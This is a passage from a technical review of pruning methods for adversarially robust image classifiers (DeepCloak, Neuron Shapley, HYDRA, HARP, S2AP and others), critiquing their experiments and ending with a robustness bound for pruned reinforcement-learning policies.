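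| Wide residual network | 640 | 25.46 | 26.52 | 28.28 | 95.37 | 94.91 |
| VGG | 512 | 23.60 | 24.43 | 25.39 | 93.63 | 93.58 |
| Small convolutional network | 200 | 55.86 | 56.04 | 56.44 | 98.27 | 98.16 |

In ResNet-164, masking two or three features raised accuracy under FGSM by almost 10 points and lowered clean accuracy by about half a point. The other networks gained about a point or less from masking 1% of their features.

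The score doesn't account for how the classifier weights each feature. If an attack changes a feature by $d$, the margin over a rival class changes by $d$ times the difference between the two classes' weights on that feature. Suppose an attack changes one feature by 2, where the weight difference is 0.1, and another by 0.5, where the weight difference is 2. The first feature moves the margin by 0.2 and the second by 1.0, but DeepCloak would remove the first because it changed more. The score also leaves out how much a feature helps on clean images.

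### Neuron Shapley

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) instead score a filter by its effect on the network's performance. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's reward among its members. Here the members are the network's $n$ filters, and the reward $V(S)$ is any chosen measure of performance when only the filters in the set $S$ are working. To switch a filter off, they fix its output at its average over a set of validation images, so that later layers still receive a typical signal. They change no other weights.

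The value of filter $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}},$$

where $N$ is the set of all filters. An equivalent description is easier to follow: put the filters in a random order, add them to an empty network one at a time, and record how much $V$ changes when filter $i$ arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders.

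In an invented network with two units, A and B, performance is 0 with neither unit, 0.5 with A alone, 0.1 with B alone and 0.8 with both. Unit A raises performance by 0.5 if it is added first and by 0.7 if it is added second, so its value is the average, 0.6. Unit B raises it by 0.1 or 0.3, so its value is 0.2. The two values add up to 0.8, the performance of the whole network.

A simpler test would remove one unit at a time from the full network, as Jordao and Pedrini did. It would credit A with 0.7 and B with 0.3, which add up to more than the total. The test fails badly when units duplicate each other. If either A or B alone were enough for a performance of 0.8, removing just one would change nothing, and the test would credit both with zero, whereas their Shapley values would be 0.4 each.

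The exact calculation is impossible for a large network. Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, has 17,216 filters and therefore $2^{17{,}216}$ possible sets of filters. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by sampling random orders and removing filters from the full network in each order. They stop when performance falls below a threshold and assume that the remaining filters contribute nothing. Removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random is enough to break it, so stopping early avoids most of the computation.

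A multi-armed bandit algorithm reduces computation further by choosing where more samples would be most useful. It keeps a confidence interval for each filter's value and continues sampling only the filters whose interval contains the 100th-largest value, because the others are already clearly inside or outside the top 100. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network, it needed about 9% as many samples as ordinary sampling.

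### Removing 16 filters from Inception-v3

To find the filters that help an attacker, Ghorbani and Zou define the performance measure as

$$V = \text{attack success rate} - \text{clean accuracy}.$$

The attack is PGD with 30 steps and an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255, and it succeeds if the network assigns the image to a randomly chosen target class. A filter gets a high value if it contributes more to the attack's success than to clean accuracy.

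This measure does not work well with early stopping. The full network has a $V$ of only about 0.26, because the attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time and clean accuracy is 74%. A low $V$ can mean either that the network has stopped working or that it resists the attack, so a threshold on $V$ could skip the sets of filters that matter most. A threshold on clean accuracy would avoid this.

Removing the 16 filters with the highest values cut the attack's success rate, the share of images given the class the attacker wanted, from nearly 100% to 0.1%. That is the rate an attacker would get by guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Clean accuracy fell from 74% to 67%. Ghorbani and Zou report that the network also recovers the right class for a large share of the attacked images, which the low success rate alone does not show.

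They compared this with neuron conductance, a gradient-based score that measures how much of the change in a network's output passes through each neuron as the input moves from a baseline to the image. Using conductance, they had to remove 20 filters to reduce the attack's success by the same amount. Clean accuracy fell by about 21 points to 53.2%, compared with a drop of 7 points under the first criterion.

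Pruning also reduced the success rate of attacks computed on other architectures, by 37% on average. These attacks are a fairer test than the original one because their examples were new to both the pruned and the unpruned network. But adversarial examples transfer best between similar networks, and removing the filters may have made Inception-v3 less like the others without moving its decision boundary away from the images.

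Ghorbani and Zou write that the pruned network is still vulnerable to a new attack from someone who knows which filters were removed.

### Why fixed adversarial examples mislead the scores

Neither group of researchers says explicitly whether it recomputed its attack for each pruned network. Gao and colleagues describe generating adversarial examples for the test images and then running them all through each model, which suggests that they used one fixed set. Ghorbani and Zou contrast robustness to the "original" adversary with vulnerability to a new one, which suggests that they did the same. Ghorbani and Zou are also unlikely to have recomputed the attack because of the time it would have taken. Scoring Inception-v3's filters by clean accuracy took them 21 hours on 100 machines. A 30-step attack needs at least 30 times as many passes through the network as an accuracy check, so recomputing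 it for every set of filters would have taken nearly four weeks with the same number of samples.

If the adversarial examples were fixed, the scores favour removals that defeat those particular examples. The best fresh attack within the budget always succeeds at least as often as the stored examples, because an attacker can still use them. Removing a filter can therefore reduce the success of the stored examples without making the network harder to attack, just as a linear classifier can correctly classify an old adversarial point again even though its boundary has moved closer to the clean input. Searching thousands of filters for the lowest success rate makes this more likely.

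Suppose that either of two units is enough for an attack to succeed, but the stored examples exploit only unit A. Leaving clean accuracy aside, the success rates and Shapley values would be:

| Attack | Neither unit | A only | B only | Both | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored examples | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fresh attack | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Judging by the stored examples, A is responsible for all of the attacks' success. Removing A lowers these examples' success rate from 100% to zero, but a new attack through B still succeeds every time.

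The difference between the two kinds of attack can be very large. In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) tested a standard-trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD. The network classified no images correctly when they computed the attack on the network itself, but 81.96% when they computed it on an adversarially trained version. This is an extreme case, because those two networks differ much more than a network and its pruned copy usually do.

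Fixed test data is less of a problem when nobody is trying to adapt to the pruning. Ghorbani and Zou also used their method on a SqueezeNet that classified faces by gender and made more errors on black women. They scored the filters on half of a set of photographs, removed the most harmful filters and tested the network on the other half. Accuracy for black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%. The gain on the second half is evidence of improvement because the photographs do not change in response to the missing filters, whereas an attacker can compute new perturbations.

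### When selection should help

Removing a few filters can greatly reduce an attack's success rate only if those filters account for most of it. If the success rate depended equally on all 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, each would account for about 0.006 percentage points, and removing 16 would lower the rate by about 0.1 points. Removing 1,700 would lower it by 10 points but leave the network barely working.

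DeepCloak's results suggest that this concentration varies between networks. In ResNet-164, masking the first 1% of the features produced three quarters of the gain from masking 5%. The wide residual network improved more gradually and was still improving slightly with 9% masked.

The harmful filters must also be mostly different from the ones that clean accuracy depends on, or removing them will lower it too much. Ghorbani and Zou report a rank correlation of just 0.3 between the filters' adversarial values and their values for clean accuracy. They take this as a sign that the filters interact differently on adversarial and clean images.

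The correlation probably understates the overlap, because the adversarial value already has clean accuracy subtracted from it. If contributions to attack success and to accuracy were unrelated and varied equally, the subtraction alone would produce a Pearson correlation of −0.71. A correlation of +0.3 therefore requires the two contributions to be positively correlated, and more strongly than 0.3. If contributions to attack success vary twice as much as contributions to accuracy, for instance, their correlation would have to be about 0.7. Rank correlations do not follow this calculation exactly, but subtraction affects them similarly. Some positive correlation is expected, since an attack can't steer a network that no longer works into a chosen class.

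Most filters also have values close to zero, so much of their ranking is probably noise, which would pull the correlation down further. The clean accuracy lost through removal is a more direct measure of overlap:

| Filters removed from Inception-v3 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 20 at random | no change |
| 16 most helpful to the attack | 67% |
| 10 most important for accuracy | 38% |
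| 20 most important for accuracy | 8% |

The 16 filters that help the attack most therefore matter more for accuracy than random filters, but much less than the filters most important for accuracy. This supports the idea that the filters that help the attack have limited overlap with those that accuracy depends on.

If the adversarial examples were fixed, however, the evidence that the harm is concentrated in a few filters is weaker. In the two-unit example, the stored attack made all the harm appear to come from A, while the fresh attack spread it evenly. The 16 filters may be the ones that one particular set of perturbations relied on. Testing this would require removing them, recomputing the attack, and scoring the remaining filters again. If the attack relied on new filters each time, the harm was never concentrated, and removing enough filters to stop the attack would probably ruin clean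 accuracy.

### Robust subnetworks in random networks

Fu and colleagues avoided the problem of stored examples by recomputing the attack throughout the search. They started with a network whose weights were random and never changed them. Each weight has a score, and the network uses only the $k$ weights with the highest scores. The search looks for a mask $\hat m$ that solves

$$\min_{m} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\bigl(f(\hat m \odot \theta,\, x_i + \delta),\, y_i\bigr), \qquad \|\hat m\|_0 \le k,$$

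where $m$ is the list of scores, $\theta$ the random weights and $\ell$ the loss. This works like adversarial training, with seven steps of PGD against the current subnetwork, except that it updates the scores instead of the weights. Choosing the top $k$ weights is a yes-or-no decision with no useful gradient, so the update pretends that the scores themselves multiply the weights.

A random network can contain a useful one because what a network computes depends on which weights are kept. Suppose a neuron should respond to images that are bright on the left and dark on the right. About half of its random weights on the left are positive, and about half on the right are negative. Keeping those weights and removing the rest produces roughly the right response without changing any of the weights that remain.

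The resulting networks were nearly as robust as adversarially trained ones. This table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Architecture | All weights, adversarially trained | 5% of random weights, selected |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 46.39% | 45.75% |
| WideResNet32 | 49.66% | 48.90% |

The search was not cheap, even though the weights stayed fixed. It took 160 epochs with PGD examples, much like adversarial training.

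Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-initialized Networks*, went further and allowed only the weights +1 and −1. They removed 99% of the weights from a ResNet34 and compared the result with a full ResNet34 after adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the accuracies were:

| Images | Budget | Full network, adversarially trained | 1% of random weights, selected |
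|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.26% | 45.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 36.63% | 34.83% |
| ImageNet100 | 2/255 | 53.92% | 33.04% |

Selection was enough on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but fell 21 points short on ImageNet100, which has as many classes as CIFAR-100 but much larger images. The 1.8-point lead on CIFAR-10 is also slightly inflated, because Liu and colleagues compared different settings on the same test images and reported the best one.

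Robust accuracy can depend heavily on how pruning is distributed across layers. At 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10, removing the same share of weights from every layer gave a robust accuracy of 34.57%. Keeping a larger share in the smaller layers raised it to 44.88%. A criterion that only ranks weights or units within each layer doesn't determine how many to remove from each one.

These experiments show that selection alone can produce a robust network, at least on small images. Fu and colleagues also ran their search on networks already trained on clean images. The search found subnetworks with decent robust accuracy, even though the full networks had almost none. These subnetworks were less robust than those found in random networks, and those found in adversarially trained networks were the most robust.

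They attribute this to how sensitive the trained features are to noise. Random noise changed the last convolutional features of the standard-trained ResNet18 much more than those of the adversarially trained one. Standard training may therefore produce weights that are harder to make robust by selection alone.

When the search over random weights had to keep or remove whole channels, Fu and colleagues found no subnetwork with decent robustness. Few whole channels of random weights are likely to be useful by chance. This failure does not rule out methods like Neuron Shapley, which remove whole filters, because trained filters already detect something. Liu and colleagues' search chose weights individually and removed every weight from about 40% of the channels in one layer. Removing channels is therefore compatible with robustness if the search can also choose weights within the remaining ones.

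### Sensitivity to the source of the images

Sazdar and colleagues target weights that respond differently to images from different sources, but their gains in robustness to attacks are among the largest reported for pruning a standard-trained network. They train a ResNet-50, then freeze its weights and learn a mask for 100,000 steps, using only clean images in both stages.

They removed 80% of the weights and attacked the result with PGD. These are accuracies in per cent on images from the sources used in training. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and OfficeHome contains everyday objects in several styles:

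| PGD budget | PACS, full | PACS, pruned | OfficeHome, full | OfficeHome, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 95.98 | 96.19 | 82.03 | 78.33 |
| 0.5/255 | 81.04 | 91.37 | 56.20 | 66.26 |
| 2/255 | 35.52 | 69.32 | 19.11 | 34.49 |
| 8/255 | 5.66 | 12.41 | 2.54 | 4.13 |

At 2/255, pruning nearly doubled robust accuracy on both datasets. Clean accuracy hardly changed on PACS and fell on OfficeHome, so it cannot explain these gains. On images from a source the network had not seen in training, the gains at 2/255 were smaller but still large, at 22 points on PACS and 8 on OfficeHome. At 8/255, robust accuracy on these images fell slightly on PACS and rose by only 0.4 points on OfficeHome.

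Sazdar and colleagues suggest that weights sensitive to a change of source may also be the ones that attackers exploit. They acknowledge that these are different properties. A weight is sensitive to source when different sources call for different changes to it, whereas attackers exploit a steep response to changes in the image.

Their experiments don't show whether the criterion caused the gain, because they didn't attack any network pruned by another method. Magnitude pruning would be an informative comparison at 40% sparsity, where it kept clean accuracy on unseen PACS sources at 84.32%, down from 84.38% before pruning. It would be a poor comparison at 80%, where accuracy fell to 46.92%. A better control would be their own method without the score for disagreement between sources. They built this version but compared only its clean accuracy. If it were equally robust, the gain would come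 from learning a mask on clean images, with or without the score. Learning the mask takes 100,000 training steps, which could have increased the margins even though the weights are frozen.

The attack was also fairly weak, with 5 steps at the smaller budgets and 10 at budgets of 2/255 and above. If learning the mask greatly increased the scale of the scores, the loss on correctly classified images could become almost flat, leaving PGD little gradient to follow. AutoAttack includes an attack whose loss does not depend on the scale of the scores, so running it on both networks would help distinguish greater robustness from gradient masking.

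## Learning what to prune from adversarial examples

Several methods learn a pruning mask from adversarial examples and recompute those examples as the mask changes. This avoids the problem of stored examples, but most of these methods also train the weights on the same attacks. A 2024 survey by Piras and colleagues describes 26 methods for producing pruned, robust networks, and lists only one that trains on clean images both before and after pruning. When a method includes adversarial training, most of the pruned network's robustness may come from that training and little from the choice of what to remove.

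### Adversarial Neural Pruning

Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, start from the idea that attacks succeed by distorting a network's hidden features, and that some features distort much more than others. They define the vulnerability of feature $k$ in layer $l$ as its average change under attack:

$$v_{lk} = \mathbb{E}\,|z_{lk} - \tilde z_{lk}|,$$

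where $z_{lk}$ is the feature's value on a clean image and $\tilde z_{lk}$ its value on the adversarial version. Averaging over the features in each layer, and then over the layers, gives the vulnerability $V$ of the whole network.

DeepCloak scores features in nearly this way and removes those with the highest scores. Madaan and colleagues learn a mask that minimises the loss under fresh attacks, rather than ranking features by vulnerability. Fu and colleagues' search is similar, but Madaan and colleagues' mask covers whole units and the number to keep is not fixed in advance. Minimising this loss takes account of how later layers use a feature, which DeepCloak's score ignores, so a feature that changes a lot can stay if it still helps the network to classify attacked images.

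The mask is Bayesian, which here means that the method learns a probability $\pi_k$ of keeping each neuron or filter. In training, it draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$m_k = \frac{1}{1 + r^{1/\tau}}, \qquad r = \frac{(1-\pi_k)(1-u)}{\pi_k\,u}.$$

A small $\tau$ pushes $m_k$ close to 0 or 1, but the formula stays smooth, so gradients can still adjust $\pi_k$. If $\pi_k$ is 0.9, $m_k$ exceeds one half in 90% of draws. A penalty pulls the probabilities towards a prior distribution that favours dropping units, and the penalty's strength controls the final sparsity. At the end, the method removes the units that the mask almost never keeps.

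This search also updates the weights. At each step, PGD attacks the current masked network. One update then adjusts the mask to lower the loss on the attacked images, and another adjusts the weights to lower the loss on both clean and attacked images. The weights' objective can also include the vulnerability suppression loss, $\lambda V$, which penalizes changes in features under attack.

Madaan and colleagues tested a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with 40-step PGD at a budget of 0.03. The results are averages over five seeds:

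| Network | Clean | Under PGD | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 92.76% | 13.79% | 0.077 |
| Ordinary Bayesian pruning | 92.91% | 14.30% | 0.037 |
| Adversarial training | 87.50% | 49.85% | 0.050 |
| Adversarial training of a pretrained network | 87.50% | 52.25% | 0.041 |
| Adversarial training with suppression loss | 87.44% | 51.52% | 0.024 |
| Adversarially learned pruning | 88.36% | 55.63% | 0.022 |
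| Adversarially learned pruning with suppression loss | 88.18% | 56.21% | 0.019 |

Ordinary Bayesian pruning learns the same kind of mask from clean images. It removed 76% of the units and raised robust accuracy by 0.51 points, with a standard error of about 0.4, so the gain could be due to chance. A second ordinary Bayesian method, which limits the information passing between layers, lowered robust accuracy to 12.28%.

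The baseline of 13.79% may be too high. *HYDRA* (2020) reports 0% for a standard-trained VGG-16 under a longer PGD attack with almost the same perturbation limit (8/255, or 0.031). The networks may have been trained differently, but the weaker attack used for the baseline probably missed some adversarial examples, so a half-point difference it finds between two networks is hard to interpret.

On CIFAR-10, Madaan and colleagues' adversarially learned pruning beat adversarial training of a pretrained network by 3.38 points. It beat adversarial training without pretraining by 5.78 points, but the first comparison is fairer because their method also starts from a network already trained on clean images. On MNIST and CIFAR-100, the fairer comparison gives gains of about two points. Adversarial training alone had a much larger effect, adding 36 points to the standard network on CIFAR-10.

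To test whether the choice of units matters, Madaan and colleagues learned a Bayesian mask by ordinary pruning, froze it, and then trained the remaining network adversarially. This network was only marginally more robust than an adversarially trained unpruned network, and it was less accurate on clean images. Having fewer units therefore doesn't explain the larger gain from the adversarially learned mask.

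But the two procedures differ in more than the loss used to learn the mask. In the adversarial version, the mask and the weights can adapt to each other throughout training, and the random mask values may act as regularisation. A closer control would be to learn the mask on clean images while training the weights on adversarial ones. Another would be to keep the final adversarially learned mask fixed, reset the surviving weights and train them again. If the choice of units were responsible for the gain, this retrained network should recover most of it.

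### What the vulnerability measure counts

Ordinary Bayesian pruning lowered the vulnerability of the CIFAR-10 network from 0.077 to 0.037, while the adversarially trained network had a vulnerability of 0.050. Yet under attack the pruned network classified 14.30% of images correctly, and the adversarially trained network 49.85%. Vulnerability therefore ranks these two networks in the wrong order, which a measure of the cause of adversarial failure should not do.

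The most likely reason is that removed features stay in the average as zeros. Madaan and colleagues write that sparsity suppresses vulnerability to zero, and their histograms of feature vulnerability include a count of zeros. Suppose a layer has four features that each change by 0.08 under attack, and the later layers use only one of them. Removing the other three lowers the average from 0.08 to 0.02 without changing the network's output on any image.

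A rough correction divides the reported vulnerability by the share of units that remain:

| Network | Units remaining | Reported vulnerability | Average per surviving unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 100% | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| Ordinary Bayesian pruning | 24.1% | 0.037 | 0.154 |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Adversarially learned pruning with suppression loss | 23.5% | 0.019 | 0.081 |

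On this estimate, the surviving features of the ordinarily pruned network change twice as much as those of the original. Even in the most robust network, the surviving features change more than those of the adversarially trained one. The correction is crude because the measure gives every layer equal weight, while pruning removes different shares of different layers. If the largest layers lost the most units, the true averages would be lower than these estimates. Still, it shows that zeros alone could account for the whole drop under ordinary pruning.

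Vulnerability also fails to track robustness in networks without pruning. An adversarially trained Bayesian network, which has random weights, reached 51.87% robust accuracy with a vulnerability of 0.267, more than three times the standard network's vulnerability. Part of that vulnerability may come from the random weights rather than the attack, if the clean and attacked images were processed with different draws of the weights. That explanation does not apply to MNIST, where adversarial training of a pretrained network gave a vulnerability of 0.412 and a robust accuracy of 88.26%. The standard network had a vulnerability of only 0.129 but classified no attacked images correctly.

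Another weakness of the vulnerability measure is that it depends on the scale of the features. In a network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, halving one layer's weights and biases and doubling the next layer's weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the first layer's measured vulnerability. The suppression loss can therefore fall because features shrink, even if they resist the attack no better. When Madaan and colleagues added this loss to ordinary adversarial training, measured vulnerability fell from 0.050 to 0.024, but robust accuracy rose by only 1.67 points. Adding it to adversarially learned pruning raised robust accuracy by 0.58 points.

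The learned mask's objective does not include this measure, so the mask's improved robustness does not depend on it. But the figures do not support the explanation that pruning works by removing the most distorted features. A direct test could divide each feature by its typical size, then compare the vulnerability of the removed and kept units in the network before pruning.

### Importance scores in HYDRA

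HYDRA chooses which weights to keep and trains them in separate steps. It first trains a network adversarially, then freezes the weights and learns an importance score for each one over 20 epochs, using the kind of search that Fu and colleagues later ran on random networks. A mask keeps the weights with the largest absolute scores and removes the rest. Finally, HYDRA fixes the mask and trains the remaining weights adversarially for 100 epochs.

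The starting scores turn out to matter a great deal. *HYDRA* sets them in proportion to the trained weights:

$$s_i^{(0)} = \sqrt{\frac{6}{n_i}}\;\frac{\theta_i}{\max|\theta|},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of inputs to the weight's neuron or filter and the maximum is over the weights in the same layer. The first mask therefore keeps the largest weights in each layer, exactly as magnitude pruning would. Learning then replaces some of them with smaller weights that do more to reduce the loss under attack.

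These are robust accuracies for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD with 10 restarts, at a budget of 8/255. The unpruned network scored 51.9%:

| Weights removed | Sparse network from scratch | Magnitude pruning | HYDRA, random starting scores | HYDRA, scaled starting scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45.6% | 47.7% | 44.8–45.2% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 42.3% | 45.2% | 42.1–42.5% | 48.7% |
| 99% | 24.6% | 34.1% | 36.4–36.8% | 41.7% |

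All of these networks received adversarial training. Replacing magnitude pruning with HYDRA's learned mask added 1.8 points at 90% sparsity and 7.6 points at 99%. The choice of weights to prune matters more when few remain, presumably because the network then has less capacity to recover from a bad choice during fine-tuning. Across all of the paper's datasets, architectures and training methods, HYDRA's average gain over magnitude pruning was 5.1 points.

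HYDRA's learned mask did worse than magnitude pruning at 90% and 95% sparsity when its scores started at random values. Training the mask on an adversarial loss does not guarantee a better choice of what to prune, because the search may fail to find one. HYDRA's advantage at these sparsities comes from starting with scores based on weight magnitude and then adjusting them with the adversarial loss.

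HYDRA mostly preserves robustness rather than increasing it. On CIFAR-10, every pruned network in the table is less robust than the full one. There are exceptions on other datasets. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, removing 90% of the weights from a wide residual network raised robust accuracy from 60.1% to 62.8%, though removing 95% lowered it to 59.8%. Robustness is harder to preserve when pruning whole filters. Removing half of VGG-16's filters by magnitude reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51% to 34.7%, and with HYDRA's choice of filters it was still only 38.0%.

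### The mask before and after fine-tuning

A learned mask can be unstable. If two weights have scores of 0.501 and 0.500 and there is room for only one of them, a tiny update can swap them, and many such swaps can change the loss abruptly. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, address this by looking for scores whose neighbours also give a low loss:

$$\min_s \; \max_{\|z_l\| \le \gamma\|s_l\|} \hat L\bigl(w \odot M(s+z,k)\bigr).$$

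Here $\hat L$ is the loss under attack, $M(s,k)$ keeps the $k$ weights with the highest scores, and $z_l$ is a change to the scores in layer $l$, no larger than a small fraction $\gamma$ of their size. In each step, S2AP attacks the images, moves the scores in the direction that raises the loss most, computes an update at the moved scores, and undoes the move. This made pruning about 15% slower.

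S2AP can be added to HYDRA or to HARP, a similar method that also learns how much to remove from each layer. On CIFAR-10, it raised final robust accuracy under AutoAttack by up to about two points. But S2AP also perturbs the weights in a similar way during fine-tuning, so the final accuracies do not isolate the effect of the mask.

For that reason, Piras and colleagues also tested the masks before fine-tuning, on the original adversarially trained weights. S2AP gave the more robust mask in 39 of 48 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, the differences were below two points for ResNet18 and the wide residual network. For VGG-16 at 99% sparsity, S2AP raised the robust accuracy of HARP's mask from 24.22% to 36.41%. They chose the $\gamma$ with the best robust accuracy for each combination of network and dataset, which would slightly favour S2AP if they measured this on the test images.

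Their results for the original methods, without S2AP, help to answer how much fine-tuning contributes. These are AutoAttack accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Network and sparsity | Unpruned | HYDRA mask only | HYDRA after fine-tuning | HARP mask only | HARP after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 90% | 49.36 | 47.41 | 46.76 | 49.42 | 49.47 |
| ResNet18, 99% | 49.36 | 35.15 | 36.10 | 40.99 | 42.24 |
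| VGG-16, 90% | 45.09 | 38.12 | 43.07 | 41.69 | 45.53 |
| VGG-16, 99% | 45.09 | 20.54 | 33.24 | 24.22 | 41.38 |

For ResNet18, fine-tuning changed robust accuracy by about a point or less. HARP could remove 90% of the adversarially trained weights without fine-tuning the rest and lose no robust accuracy. For VGG-16 with 99% of its weights pruned, fine-tuning added 13 points to HYDRA's robust accuracy and 17 to HARP's. Whether the mask or the fine-tuning matters more therefore depends on the architecture and on how much robust accuracy is left to recover after pruning.

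At 99% sparsity, HARP beats HYDRA by six points on ResNet18 and eight on VGG-16 after fine-tuning, probably largely because it prunes different layers at different rates. Liu and colleagues also gained ten points in random networks by changing how sparsity was distributed across layers. A comparison of pruning criteria should therefore fix the share of weights removed from each layer. Otherwise, a method may win by removing fewer weights from a fragile layer, regardless of which ones it removes.

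On SVHN, HARP's mask alone seems to have made an adversarially trained ResNet18 more robust, but fine-tuning removed the benefit. The unpruned network had a robust accuracy of 42.08%. HARP's 90% mask raised this to 49.04% with the weights frozen, but after fine-tuning it was only 40.14%. Overfitting to the training attacks could explain the loss. The mask search also trains on adversarial images, so one would not expect the same seven-point gain from removing small weights. The mask could also have reduced clean accuracy somewhat.

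Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Beyond Pruning Criteria*, argue more generally that fine-tuning matters more than the pruning criterion. They removed channels from VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with three seeds. They compared random selection with four ordinary criteria, including weight magnitude and estimates of how much removing a channel would change the loss. After similar fine-tuning, all five methods gave similar clean accuracy and robust accuracy under FGSM and 20-step PGD at 8/255. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples improved robustness considerably. Beyond a compression of about 60 to 70%, accuracy and robustness fell with every criterion.

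This is good evidence that ordinary criteria are nearly interchangeable when fine-tuning follows. It is weaker evidence about robustness-aware criteria, because none of the five takes attacks into account. It is also consistent with HYDRA, whose advantage over magnitude pruning was small at 90% sparsity and large only at 99%. Random removal did about as well as the rest, which suggests that any new criterion should have to beat random removal with the same share removed from each layer and the same fine-tuning.

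Bai and colleagues use attacks to decide how much to remove from each layer. They perturb one layer's weights at a time, within a fixed limit, in the direction that raises the loss on adversarial images, and measure how much the loss rises. They remove fewer channels from layers where it rises more, and use an ordinary criterion to choose the channels within each layer. Because fine-tuning mixes adversarial images into the training data, the resulting robustness could come from the pruning or from this training.

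### Freezing a standard-trained network

To separate the two sources, an experimenter can train a network on clean images, freeze its weights, learn a mask against fresh attacks, and test the result without fine-tuning. Fu and colleagues ran such a search, and *HYDRA* had reported a version of it earlier. Its standard-trained VGG-16 had 95.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. Learning which half of the weights to remove, with no fine-tuning, raised robust accuracy to 43.5%. The full network reached 51.9% after adversarial training, so the choice of weights alone recovered more than four fifths of that.

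This is by far the largest gain reported in these experiments from pruning a standard-trained network at this budget. It shows that such methods can produce robustness without adversarial training of the weights, but not that standard training had already produced a robust classifier whose robustness was masked by a few harmful weights.

Learning a mask is a form of adversarial training that switches weights on or off instead of adjusting them. There are 252 ways to keep 5 weights out of 10, and about $10^{29}$ ways to keep 50 out of 100. VGG-16 has nearly 15 million weights, so a search over its masks has enormous freedom to build a new classifier from the existing weights. Selecting from random weights works nearly as well as adversarial training, which also suggests that learning a mask can build a new classifier. Fu and colleagues found that standard-trained weights were a worse starting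 point than random ones.

HYDRA also reports a search for clean accuracy within an adversarially trained VGG-16, which had a clean accuracy of 82.7% before pruning. The search, again with half of the weights removed and the others frozen, found a subnetwork with a clean accuracy of 94.1%. A different half of the same weights gave a robust accuracy of 51.4%. So one set of weights can yield an accurate network or a robust one, and the effect of a single weight on robustness depends on which others remain.

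VGG-16 often includes batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using statistics that normally keep updating during training. If these statistics also update during the search, the network adapts even though the surviving weights are frozen, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of selection. Clean accuracy also matters, since a subnetwork with 43.5% robust accuracy would be much less useful at 70% clean accuracy than at 90%. Attacking the subnetwork that the search selected for clean accuracy would show how much robustness comes from removing half of the weights without considering attacks.

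Masking whole filters instead of individual weights would reveal more about why networks fail under attack. VGG-16 has only 4,224 convolutional filters, so a filter mask is far less able than a weight mask to create a new classifier. Neuron Shapley tried something similar but probably scored filters on stored examples. Adversarial Neural Pruning uses fresh attacks and removes whole units, but it also changes the weights. The missing experiment would remove perhaps 5 or 10% of a standard-trained network's filters and keep everything else frozen. It would compare three masks that remove the same number of filters from each layer: one learned under fresh attacks, one learned on clean images, and one random. If only the mask learned under attack resisted AutoAttack better than the full network, a limited group of filters would account for part of the network's vulnerability. If both learned masks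 improved robustness equally, the benefit would come from learning a mask, with or without attacks.

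## Pruned control policies and chat models

Researchers have reported that mild pruning can make robot controllers and chatbots more robust to attack. An image classifier is robust if it keeps the correct label within a perturbation budget. That definition doesn't fit a controller, which has no single correct label at each moment, or a chatbot, because an attacker can rewrite the whole request. Researchers instead measure the reward that a controller still collects under attack, or the share of harmful requests that a chatbot refuses.

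### A guarantee for control policies

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* studies reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. The program learns a policy, here a network that takes an observation and gives a probability for each possible action. At every step, the adversary changes the observation by at most $\epsilon$. The policy acts on the false observation, but the action's effect depends on the environment's true state. For example, a walking robot might slightly misread a joint angle and push off too early, and such errors can accumulate over many steps.

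Write $V(s)$ for the average discounted reward that the policy collects from state $s$ without an attack, and $\tilde V(s)$ for the same quantity under the strongest possible adversary. The theorem assumes a feedforward network whose activation functions have bounded slope. The network's outputs must be either scores that a softmax turns into probabilities, or the mean of a bell curve with a fixed spread. Then

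$$\max_s\,\{V(s) - \tilde V(s)\} \le \alpha\, c\, \tilde L\, \epsilon, \qquad \tilde L = \prod_{\ell} \min\left\{\|W_\ell\|_F,\ \sqrt{\|W_\ell\|_1\|W_\ell\|_\infty}\right\},$$

if the activation functions have a slope of at most 1. Here $\|W\|_1$ and $\|W\|_\infty$ are the largest column and row sums of absolute weights. The proof has three steps. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ changes the network's outputs by at most $\tilde L\epsilon$. This changes the action probabilities by at most $c\tilde L\epsilon$, which in turn costs at most $\alpha$ times as much reward.

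Pruning sets some weights to zero, so none of the norms in the product can increase. Pruning therefore cannot increase $\tilde L$, and so cannot increase the upper bound on the gap between $V$ and $\tilde V$. The gap itself can still grow as long as it stays below the bound.

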